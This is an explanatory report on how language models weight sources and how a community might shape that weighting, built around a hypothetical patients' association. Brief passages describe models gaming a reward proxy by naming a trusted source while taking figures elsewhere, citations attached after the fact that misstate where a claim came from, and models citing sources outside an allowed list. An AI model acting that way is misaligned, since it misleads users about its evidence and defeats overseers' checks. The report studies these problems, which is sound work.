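# Training language models to weight sources by what a community values and trusts

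## What does it mean for a model to weight sources as a community would?

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models, and people now ask them questions on which sources disagree, such as how much of a medicine to take or whether a side effect is common. The answer depends on which sources went into it and how much each one counted. *Source weighting* means how much a source's content influences a model's answer, whether because the system selects the source, the answer cites it, or the answer repeats its claims as true.

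Today, the companies that develop language models largely determine how the models weight sources, partly on purpose and partly by accident. In principle, a *community* could do this instead. A community here is a defined group of people affected by the answers, whose judgments somebody collects and combines. The group might send ratings to the developer or train a model further itself. The hope is that the sources its members value and trust would then count for more in the answers they get.

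### Three sources and one tablet

A hypothetical patients' association gives its members an assistant that runs on a commercial model. A member asks about a tablet that they and most other members take, and the assistant finds three documents. The medicines regulator's leaflet sets the dose at two tablets a day and lists fatigue as a rare side effect. A newspaper reporter writes that many patients manage on one tablet a day and that the side effects are mild. On the patient forum, dozens of people describe exhaustion bad enough to keep them off work, and several have halved their dose without telling a doctor.

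How much the members trust each of these sources depends on the topic. They rely on the regulator for dosage and would be alarmed if the model recommended the forum's half dose. But they want the model to use the forum's reports of side effects, because the leaflet doesn't describe how tiredness affects a working week. A single trust score per source can't represent this, so the weight has to depend on both the source *s* and the topic *t*, as some function *w*(*s*, *t*), with *w*(forum, dosage) close to zero and *w*(forum, side effects) high.

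Even a "high" weight is ambiguous. The assistant could report that many forum members describe severe exhaustion, and name the forum, without asserting that the tablet causes it. It would then be selecting and citing the forum generously while accepting only part of what members say, which is probably what they mean by wanting the forum to be heard.

### Values, trust and accuracy

The members' wishes mix up values, trust and accuracy. Their *values* determine what matters, so exhaustion that ends a career deserves space in the answer even if it never puts anyone in hospital. A *trust* judgment is a person's stated view of how far to rely on a source for a given kind of question, and it can be mistaken. *Accuracy* is about who is right, regardless of what anyone thinks. The forum's posters know their own exhaustion better than any regulator does, so members have good grounds to trust the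 forum on how severe the exhaustion is. But people who feel fine rarely post, so members lack good grounds to trust it on how common the exhaustion is.

A single rating doesn't show why a community member likes an answer. Suppose she gives a high rating to an answer that puts forum posts first. She may care about the problem the posts raise, trust the people who wrote them, or happen to know that they're right, and her rating would look the same in each case. A model trained on such ratings can't learn to tell these reasons apart unless she was asked about each one separately.

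On the website of their project, Civic AI, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI distinguish disputes over fact from disputes over values. They want factual disputes to be checked. For disputes over values, they propose *bridging*, which means scoring a proposal by the support it gets from people who usually disagree. They acknowledge that somebody has to decide what counts as checked. Peer reviewers, statistical offices and courts do that work, and Tang and Green want those bodies to be open to challenge too.

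*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, says that depending on an encyclopedia is healthy so long as the reader's trust responds to how reliable the encyclopedia is. That standard fits this case well, and it implies that the members should trust the regulator for its record on dosage and trust it less if the record gets worse.

### Where a source gains or loses influence

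This can happen at four points, and the earliest is the training data. A developer first adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. If the developer leaves the forum out of that text, the model learns nothing from it. This stage is over by the time the association rents the model. The influence of the training data is also hard to trace, because the model can answer without any document in its input.

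In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search component fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. *MegaMem* (2026) describes one such pipeline in separate stages: a broad search gathers candidates, a reranker picks the passages, the model answers under an instruction to use only those passages, and a last module lists the sources. If the reranker drops a forum post, that post can't affect the answer unless the model already learned its content in training.

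The passages may then conflict. If the dose is two tablets in the leaflet and one on the forum, the model can repeat one figure, report both, or fall back on what it learned in training, which may match neither document. Models have source preferences of their own that affect this choice, and researchers have begun to measure them.

The citation comes last and is the only one of the four that a reader normally sees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses "attribute" in its dictionary sense of indicating a cause, so a citation is a claim about where the statement came from. That claim can be false even when the cited document supports the statement, because the model may have produced the statement from its training and the system may have attached a matching document later. *SAFE* (2025) describes a family of methods in which the system writes the answer first and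 then searches for references to support it.

The *MegaMem* pipeline also lists its sources after the answer is complete. When its developers removed the module that does this, the average number of documents listed rose from 2.31 to 5.00, while answer quality stayed the same. A community that judged source weighting by the reference list would have seen a big change even though the evidence behind the answers hadn't changed.

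### Why attention doesn't show belief

It's tempting to skip the reference list and look inside the model. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a design that cuts the input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. Information moves between tokens by a computation called *attention*, which many small components, the attention heads, carry out in every layer of the model. For token *i*, a head scores each token *j* up to that point, turns the scores into fractions that add up to one, and mixes the tokens in those proportions:

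$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{w\le i}\exp(s_{iw})},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,W v_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score, $v_j$ the list of numbers for token *j*, $W$ a matrix of learned parameters, and $z_i$ the mixture that the head outputs. If the forum post's tokens receive 0.4 of the total, the forum appears to have supplied 40 percent of the answer.

The amount of attention a model gives a source doesn't show how much it relies on that source, as the first token of the input illustrates. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, almost 80 percent of the attention goes to this token, which is usually just a marker for the start of the text. They explain this as a way for the model to put attention where it has little effect. In an attention head that they examined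 closely in Gemma 7B, a smaller Google model, the numbers attached to the marker are very small, so attending to it changes almost nothing. They also changed a single word in the input to Gemma 7B ("greatest" to "best", for instance) and found that the effect spread much further through the model when the marker was removed.

So a high attention value can mean that a head is contributing little to the output. *BOS Summary* (2026), which is about models that handle images as well as text, cites more recent work for the view that the first token carries general information that shapes the output. Even if that's right, that token isn't a source that anyone could trust or distrust.

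Attention to an actual document is better evidence, but it still isn't evidence of belief. A model that warns members against copying the forum's half dose has to draw on the forum post to reject it. Researchers have also disputed whether attention explains a model's output at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention inside trained text classifiers. They could often set the largest attention value to zero without changing the overall prediction, as *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) recounts, and they concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

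There is also some evidence that attention can help explain a model's output. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarises a rejoinder titled "Attention is not not Explanation", which found that the artificial attention patterns performed less reliably than the learned ones. In what *CiteFix* (2025) calls a toy experiment, with a small Qwen model and a few documents about cricket, attention peaked near the passage that held each answer.

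In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a different method to trace answers to particular sentences in the input. They measure how far two probability distributions differ, and they still describe the general problem as hard and computationally demanding. For the association, an audit of source weighting would start with the simplest check, which is to remove the forum post, ask again and see what changes.

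### How training could shift the weights

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates its effect by giving two models an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, which has had only its initial training, gives the name and then continues with other office-holders and scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has been fine-tuned, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

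The simplest kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers token by token. Learning from human feedback works on whole answers, and Lambert describes it in three steps. A developer first trains a model that can follow questions. People then compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the first model to write answers that score higher.

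In the association's version, members might compare two replies about the tablet, one that gives the regulator's dose and then the forum's complaints, naming the source of each, and another that blends all three documents into one paragraph without attribution. After training on enough of these comparisons, the reward model would score new replies on the members' behalf.

Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and a model can earn a high score by naming the regulator while taking its figure from somewhere else. He also describes this kind of training as largely a matter of style, though he rejects the stronger view that it is only superficial. Members could therefore get answers that sound like the association but still rest on whichever sources the model favoured before.

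### Attentiveness, from care ethics to assistants

The idea that a community should have this power comes more from ethics than from engineering. Joan Tronto, of the University of Minnesota, is a leading writer on care ethics, which starts from people's dependence on one another. She defines attentiveness as setting self-interest aside, with a "capacity genuinely to look from the perspective of the one in need". She calls its opposite privileged irresponsibility, in which people in a superior position don't have to notice others' needs. Tang and Green made attentiveness, which is unrelated to attention in a transformer, the first of six principles for AI in their "6-Pack of Care".

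On its attentiveness page, Civic AI asks organisers to link every summary to its sources, mark disagreements and seek out people who haven't spoken. It also lists "false balance", treating harmful claims as equal, as a possible failure. This advice is about whose needs get noticed. Applying it to which documents a model relies on is an extension, but a natural one, because the association's members use the forum to say what the leaflet leaves out.

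Tang makes the political case in an essay for AI Frontiers, *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), in which attentiveness means "giving the people real, ongoing power to steer technology". She objects that a few companies choose the training data and define good behaviour for everyone. Her proposals include assistants that communities tune to their own histories, dialects and norms, partly through reinforcement learning from community feedback. This method rewards output that people with opposing views find reasonable. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Tang adds that local computers aren't enough, since a country can own the servers and still run a model with the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing.

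Her main example is Taiwan's response to AI-generated scam advertisements. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random citizens, and 447 people who were representative of the population deliberated in groups of ten. New laws followed within months. The essay describes the scam ads as "gone" by 2025, but in a speech the next March, Tang (2026) gave a 94 percent reduction in ads that impersonate someone, which is the safer figure. It's an impressive case of ordinary people settling a question about deception, but they did so through legislation, and no model learned from them which sources to use.

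*VASTU* (2026), which comes closer to the technical claim, tested whether four families of models could recognise the contributions that 15 online communities valued. With a plain prompt, models discarded over 80 percent of what the communities approved of. Models trained for one community consistently outperformed models trained for all of them, and the same features of language predicted approval in one type of community and disapproval in another. These results concern posts, and liking a post is different from trusting a source. Still, they give developers reason to doubt that one general model can guess what each community values.

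### The case for leaving it to the developer

The case for letting developers decide how to weight sources is stronger than Tang's picture of decisions behind closed doors suggests. Anthropic trains Claude and accepts ultimate responsibility for it. If the assistant passes on the forum's half dose and somebody falls ill, the members who rated the forum highly won't have to answer for it. Anthropic also asks its models to be sceptical of unreliable websites, which protects members of careless and careful communities equally. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their rules, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that the public needs a clear framework for how models should behave. Outsiders can read such rules and object to them, which is much harder to do with weights that a model learned from thousands of ratings.

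A community's own judgments can also be unfair. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) presents a way to train models on what a community accepts in practice. It warns that acceptance reflects the active participants and the moderators, so the method may encode the values of whoever holds power there, including exclusionary ones. For mental health forums, it calls for consulting the people affected before anyone deploys such a model, and a patients' association is a similar case. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, goes further and raises five objections to wider and deeper public participation in governing AI. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, respond that eight common sceptical arguments of this kind seem plausible but are misconceptions.

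The two camps differ less in practice than their titles suggest. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* calls existing alignment methods "indispensable" and offers its own as a complement. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude adjust its default behaviour within limits, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users and developers can override. The association could therefore already ask for a good deal. The remaining dispute is over which weights a community may change. Giving the forum more weight on side effects looks like an ordinary change of default. But a developer has good reason to refuse to let the forum overrule the regulator on dosage, even if most of the members ask for it.

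## Which sources do language models already favour?

If the patients' association did no training, its assistant would still weight the leaflet, the newspaper and the forum in some way, and any later training would start from that weighting. A *source preference* is a model's measured tendency to favour one source over another when their content is equally plausible. "Preference" here describes a statistical pattern and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

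### Separating the source from the claim

Real sources make these preferences hard to measure. A model that repeats a drug dose given by a regulator may favour regulators, or it may have met the correct dose many times in training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the sources, so none of the 13 models they tested could have learned the right answer in training. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, and changed one attribute at a time to an equally plausible value, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. They attributed each description to a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user with a handle like @GrantedMortal7505.

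Each model saw the two descriptions as tables, followed by a question (what is this person's nationality?) and two possible answers, A and B. The researchers ignored what the model wrote and looked at the probability it gave to each letter, scaled so that the two added up to one. They did this once for the input without sources, *C*, and once for the same input with sources, *C′*. The source preference for that pair is the difference:

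$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.70 when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user, the source preference is 0.15 in the registry's favour. Subtracting the first probability matters because a model may favour A for reasons unrelated to the sources. Models also tend to favour one position in the input, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

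### Institutions first, individuals last

All 13 models favoured a description with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both descriptions had sources, the models overall preferred government, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Within a source type, every model leaned towards the newspaper with the larger circulation and the social media account with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles made little difference.

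Schuster and colleagues tested whether the forced choice had created the preference by adding a third option, "Can't be answered", since an honest reader would decline to answer. Most models gave it only a small share of the probability, and the three OLMo-2 models never gave it more than 1.3 percent on average. Eleven models also ranked the sources in the same order as before.

Government sources may have led partly because they were more relevant. The researchers matched the invented agencies to the subject, so facts about people were attributed to a civil registry, which would be expected to hold dates of birth. The newspapers and individuals had no such advantage.

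The association would find this order useful for questions about dosage but unhelpful for questions about side effects. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend it as a standard. They say that no hierarchy is perfect regardless of context, and that people from marginalised groups can be more credible than the institutions that speak over them.

### Repetition overturns the order

Dozens of posts from the forum may reach the model alongside a single leaflet from the regulator. Schuster and colleagues tested a small version of this by setting one government source against social media sources in three arrangements. They measured how far each arrangement shifted the source preference from a baseline of one government table against one social media table.

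| What the model saw on the social media side | Average change, in percentage points | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.04 | Social media |
| Two users who agree, each with a separate table | 33.90 | Social media |
| Two users who agree, named above a single table | 6.17 | Government |

In these results, the models were swayed mainly by seeing the same text again, a tendency called *repetition bias*. Replacing the repeated user with a second, independent one added less than four points, though two independent sources ought to count for more than one source repeated. Naming two users above one table also had little effect.

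This is alarming in the tablet case. If several forum posts mention half a tablet and the leaflet mentions two tablets once, even a model that otherwise ranks regulators first could choose half a tablet because it appears more often. Repetition could also help the regulator if five websites had copied its leaflet and the search component fetched all five. The repeated tables were identical, but real posts differ in wording, so the size of the effect on a forum is a guess.

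Schuster and colleagues also tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the bias but usually didn't restore the original order. Fine-tuning combined with a credibility prompt worked much better on the one small model they tried it on.

### Real names and different topics

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six providers on real news outlets, research journals and conferences, and online shops, which have reputations that invented sources lack. They gave each model two items with the same meaning but different source names and asked which was better. For news stories, for example, the model had to judge journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured some sources, although a model judging only the content would have treated them equally. Larger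 models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences ranked the sources similarly.

The preferences also depended on the topic. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for papers on health and medicine, but only 19 percent of the time for papers on computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an American electronics chain, 97 percent of the time for electronics and 51 percent for groceries. So these models already have a version of the weight *w*(*s*, *t*) that the association needs, though only a rough one. For papers on computational linguistics, for example, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist conference on machine translation.

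News outlets varied less by topic, perhaps because they cover everything. That's a problem for the association, which would want the reporter's article to count for more on daily life with the tablet than on the dose.

Some of the preferences were inconsistent. Models treated a source described as "established in" a certain year differently from one described by the equivalent age in years. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time when shown its name but 53 percent when shown its X handle. Impersonators could exploit such unreliable recognition. Models asked directly to rank sources also often gave rankings that differed from those their choices implied.

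### Outlet names and article content

Khan and colleagues then tested real articles, where the writing and content can also affect the choice. They used 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story side by side. Each model picked one of the three articles with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Showing the names changed the choices substantially. Swapping them changed the choices again, and models picked right-leaning articles more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models spread their choices more evenly.

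Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found the same pattern in citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions about news from 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on the same event, and counted which articles the answers cited. Their Citation Preference Index, which is left-leaning citations minus right-leaning ones as a share of the total, ranged from 4.97 to 10.64 percent. The largest figure works out at about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones, though Dai and colleagues call it substantial.

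Much of the imbalance came from the outlets' names, since removing them reduced it sharply and swapping them almost reversed it. GPT-4o, the largest OpenAI model in the test, identified an outlet's politics 99.84 percent of the time from its name, but only 63.63 percent of the time from an article's text. Six conventional retrieval methods, run on the same articles, showed little imbalance and were much less affected by the swapped names. In this setup, then, the imbalance arose when the model chose what to cite, after the search.

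Neither experiment shows that models favour the left, because an outlet's name is associated with both its politics and its reputation. A model that had learned to treat CNN and the BBC as reliable could produce the same results as one that had learned to agree with them. Both experiments also relied on AllSides's ratings, which reflect an American view of the media.

The association may not be able to remove these preferences by telling its assistant to set them aside. Khan and colleagues instructed models not to favour any outlet, but this had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist sources. Dai and colleagues tried two such instructions, one of which asked the model to analyse each article's bias first, and the imbalance grew in nearly all cases. Prompts can also fail to limit models to chosen sources. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking*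 (2025), researchers chose ten news sources for the models to work with, but 24.9 percent of ChatGPT's attributions and 62.5 percent of Claude's were to sources outside the list.

Telling a model what to favour worked better in one case, where Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first when choosing among sellers on Amazon. It picked the cheapest offer 70 percent of the time, up from 48.4 percent. But hardly anyone has heard of those sellers, so the instruction didn't have to override an established reputation. The result is weak evidence that a line in a prompt would make a model weigh the forum fairly against a government agency.

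Hiding the names would be more effective, but Dai and colleagues advise against it. Names help a model distinguish reputable journalism from unverified pages, and without them it might cite misinformation more often. The association would have the same problem, because a model that can't distinguish the regulator from the forum can't weight them differently.

### Where the preferences come from

Nobody has yet established why language models favour some outlets over others. Khan and colleagues tested one simple explanation, that models favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text. They counted these appearances in ten widely used collections of such text, and the counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high.

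Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had markedly different source preferences. Meta trained one to follow instructions, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the other on worked answers from its much larger model, R1. Because both versions had the same initial training, the difference must come from *post-training*, which covers everything a developer does to a model after that first stage.

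This is encouraging for a community that hopes to change a model by fine-tuning. But it's a single comparison, and it shows only that further training can change source preferences, not that anyone can move them in a chosen direction. Khan and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Itzhak and colleagues, who concluded that a different kind of bias in language models, resembling human errors of reasoning, forms mostly in the initial training. If source preferences are partly like that, light fine-tuning might leave much of the old pattern in place.

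All three experiments used models that are now old, and many of the models were small. Schuster and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and didn't let them reason step by step before answering. Newer models may behave differently, but there's little reason to expect the preferences to fade with scale alone, because Khan and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both found stronger preferences in larger models.

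### What AI search products cite

The association rents a finished product, and the sources that product cites depend on the model's preferences and other factors, including the interests of the company that runs it. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared the answers that the two search engines place above their results for Chinese-language queries. One site accounted for 27.1 percent of source appearances in Baidu's answers, while the top site in Google's accounted for 6.6 percent. Baidu owned most of the sites that appeared most often in its answers.

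Access also affects which sources models favour. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that models often send readers to state media because those outlets leave their work open, while leading Western media use paywalls and block AI companies' crawlers. FDD campaigns on foreign policy and so has a cause to promote, but the mechanism is plausible.

How often a patient forum would be cited depends heavily on the product. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems for *Answer Bubbles*. Social media and forums made up 0.1 percent of citations from GPT-4o mini with web search, 8.5 percent from Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its results page), and 13.4 percent of Google's ordinary results. Chinese-language products may cite such sources more often. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026)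 found that 16.4 percent of citations went to social media and independent creators, compared with 28.8 percent to news media.

Even when a product cites forum posts, they may have little influence on its summary. Huang and colleagues also compared the summaries with the sources they cited. The summaries over-represented Wikipedia, and they under-used social media and forums by up to 22 percentage points.

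Researchers disagree about whether AI search uses more credible sources than ordinary search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries from the United States in March and April 2026. The sites that the overviews cited averaged 0.732 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the first page of ordinary results, and 29.8 percent of the cited sites didn't appear on that page. But YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five most cited sites, and the averages left out unrated links, which came mostly from social platforms and company websites. In an earlier study, Aral and colleagues sorted sites into broad classes instead of scoring each one, and found that the overviews used less credible sources than ordinary search.

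Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, compared six AI products with Google and Bing in the summer of 2025 and also found no overall advantage in credibility. Much of this result depends on how Wikipedia is rated. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets, which put Wikipedia slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Wikipedia made up 41 percent of the rated citations from Gemini, Google's chatbot, which had the lowest credibility scores. Credibility scores reflect the trust judgments of whoever compiled the ratings, so a community that trusts Wikipedia would rate the same citations higher.

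Better sources wouldn't fix every problem with the overviews. Xu and colleagues broke the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of them. The credibility of a source had little to do with whether it supported the claim.

The number of sources per answer also varies, and the forum's chance of being cited varies with it. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 4.3 links per answer across their six products, compared with 10.3 for ordinary search. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a later audit with different queries, reports higher averages of 14.7 sources per response for ChatGPT and 7.3 for Gemini.

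Language models with search can give most of their news citations to a few outlets. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from 12 search models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and found that 9 percent went to news outlets. Among OpenAI's news citations, 22.8 percent went to Reuters and 67.3 percent to the top 20 outlets. Each company's models gave about 1 percent or less of their news citations to right-leaning outlets, and about 90 percent or more to outlets that Yang classed as high quality. Yang cautions that it isn't possible to tell from such counts whether the model, the search engine or something else in the product is responsible.

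The data came from a website where people compare two answers and pick the better one, so Yang could also check whether users cared about the sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the outlets' politics nor their quality was significantly linked to which answer won. Longer answers tended to win. These users were strangers asking all sorts of questions, and patients asking about their own medicine might pay more attention to the sources. But an association that collected only an overall vote on each answer could easily train its assistant to write longer answers.

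## How can a community's trust in sources be recorded and combined?

A vote on a whole answer reveals little about which sources members trust, so the association would have to ask them about the sources directly. Their judgments will conflict, and the association needs a rule for combining several hundred of them into one set of weights. The choice of rule matters because two sensible rules, applied to the same ratings, can rank the newspaper and the regulator's leaflet in opposite orders.

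### Rating outlets directly

The obvious method is a form on which each member rates each source from 0 to 1 for each kind of question, with a "don't know" box. The ratings are direct inputs to the weight *w*(*s*, *t*).

Rating every source on every topic is also a lot of work. With thirty sources and five topics, each member would have to give 150 ratings, so most of the form would stay blank. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, has had this problem since it began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Its users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report in *Birdwatch* that after 45 weeks the median rater had rated eight notes and the median note had four ratings.

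People may disagree less about outlets than about politics. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in which crowdworkers on both sides of American politics agreed about the quality of news sources, even when they knew their ratings might change what appeared in a social media feed. Such agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

The bigger weakness is that a score doesn't record the member's reason for giving it. A member who gives the newspaper 0.2 may have caught it in a serious error or may have confused it with another paper. Other members can't tell which, so they can't correct her if she is mistaken.

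### Arguing it out on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors record their verdicts on sources, and the reasons for them, in the perennial sources list. The list covers outlets whose reliability is repeatedly discussed, and gives each a status, a short summary and links to the discussions behind it. The possible statuses are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) explains that blacklisting is mainly a defence against persistent spam links, while deprecation expresses a community consensus against a source.

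An entry in Wikipedia's list of perennial sources starts with an argument on the reliable sources noticeboard, where editors discuss particular outlets. Editors generally expect two or more significant discussions before a source joins the list, or one uninterrupted "request for comment", which formally invites other editors to give their views. A noticeboard discussion may count as significant with only two qualifying participants. According to the list's instructions, any editor may then write the entry, but deprecating a source requires a request for comment open to the whole project. The entry may only summarise what editors have already argued elsewhere, so anyone with a new argument has to take it to a forum first.

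Editors revise ratings the same way. In 2019 they deprecated a batch of outlets associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including the broadcaster 112 Ukraine. In a second request for comment in 2020, someone pointed out that the first had never discussed 112 Ukraine specifically. Editors reconsidered it, and the perennial sources list now rates it generally unreliable, a step up from deprecated. But Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide, written for editors who check new articles, warns that challenging a source on that list is much less likely to produce a new consensus than challenging one that has been discussed only once.

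The written summaries can record distinctions that a score can't. In 2018 editors deprecated Occupy Democrats, an American political site, as a reference for facts, but its entry still lets writers cite the site for its own opinions. The association wants almost the same rule for the forum.

Editors need time to argue about sources, however, and their list is short. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares Wikipedia with the AI-written Grokipedia, counts 880 domains on the list and notes that editors don't strictly enforce it. It found that 12.7 percent of English Wikipedia's citations went to generally reliable sources, 2.9 percent to generally unreliable ones and 0.04 percent to blacklisted ones. Most citations therefore went to outlets that the list doesn't rate in any of these ways, and an assistant trained on the list would have to guess how reliable they are.

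### Voting on statements

Polis is an open-source web tool in which participants write short statements and others vote on them one at a time, choosing agree, disagree or pass. Participants don't reply to each other. The association might start with "On side effects, the forum is a better guide than the leaflet", and a member might add a statement that the organisers would never have put on a form, such as "Only trust forum posts from people who have taken the tablet for a year".

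In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe software that stores votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, coding agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most cells are empty, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that gives the cleanest separation. The software isn't given anyone's age, politics or diagnosis.

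Taiwan's government used Polis in deliberations on how to regulate Uber and Airbnb. Those were policy questions. After a vote on a statement about the forum, the association would still have to work out what weight the statement implies for the forum.

### Averages and bridging

The simplest way to combine ratings is to average them, which lets a large majority outvote everyone else. Community Notes uses bridging to avoid this, and it works out which raters usually disagree from their ratings alone. Its core is a formula that predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

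$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n$$

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The first term, $\mu$, measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The user intercept $i_u$ measures how generous this rater is. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they're on opposite sides. The note intercept $i_n$ is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains, and Community Notes uses it as the note's score.

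The system finds all these numbers together, by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

$$\sum (r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\,(\mu^2+i_u^2+i_n^2)+0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)$$

The 2022 version penalized intercepts at a rate of 0.15 and factors at 0.03, so the fitted model attributed support to shared viewpoint wherever possible. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a note that divides people by viewpoint therefore gets a large factor and a small intercept, while a note that people of different viewpoints all like gets a small factor and a large intercept. A note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

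Community Notes scores notes, so the association would adapt it to score sources by replacing each note with a source and a topic, such as "the newspaper, on side effects". The ratings would probably be noisier, because raters can read a whole note before judging it, whereas a member judging a newspaper has seen only a tiny and unrepresentative part of it.

Suppose a hundred members rate two sources on side effects. Source A is the newspaper, which reported that they're mild. Eighty members who feel fine rate it 1, and twenty who have severe exhaustion rate it 0. Source B is the regulator's leaflet, which all hundred rate 0.7. To keep the arithmetic simple, set $\mu$ and the user intercepts to zero, ignore the penalties, and give the eighty a viewpoint of +1 and the twenty a viewpoint of −1. For the newspaper, the formula then has to satisfy

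$$i_A+f_A=1 \quad\text{and}\quad i_A-f_A=0,$$

which gives an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0.5. The leaflet needs no factor at all, because both camps rate it the same.

| Source | Rating by the 80 (+1) | Rating by the 20 (−1) | Average | Factor | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the newspaper | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, the leaflet | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The average prefers the newspaper and bridging prefers the leaflet. Putting the penalties back, with the viewpoints held fixed, changes either intercept by less than 0.002. (Both intercepts exceed 0.40, but that threshold means nothing here, since Twitter chose it for its own data and the example sets $\mu$ to zero.)

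The intercept doesn't depend on the size of the camps. The newspaper's is halfway between the two camps' ratings, and it would still be 0.5 if ninety-nine members loved the newspaper and one hated it. The effect is weaker in a real system, because penalties pull the viewpoint of anyone with few ratings towards zero, so a lone dissenter would need a long record of disagreeing before she counted as a camp. Still, bridging is designed to give a small camp more say than its numbers would. If the eighty rated the forum 0.1 and the twenty rated it 1, its average would be 0.28, but its intercept would be 0.55, higher than the newspaper's.

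There is decent evidence that bridging finds notes with broader appeal. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared it with a supermajority rule that required 84 percent of ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users outside the programme, bridging's picks seemed more helpful than the alternatives by about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans. For sources, though, favouring broad appeal can have drawbacks as well as benefits. A leaflet that everyone finds tolerable would rank above both a newspaper that most find excellent and the forum, which for twenty of the hundred is the only source that describes their lives.

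*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes using a predicted note intercept as a reward for training models to write notes. It would help to know what this score leaves out before training on it.

### Disagreements that don't fit on one line

The formula gives each person a single viewpoint number, but a community can split in more than one way. The association's members might disagree about how bad the side effects are and, separately, about whether to trust official bodies at all.

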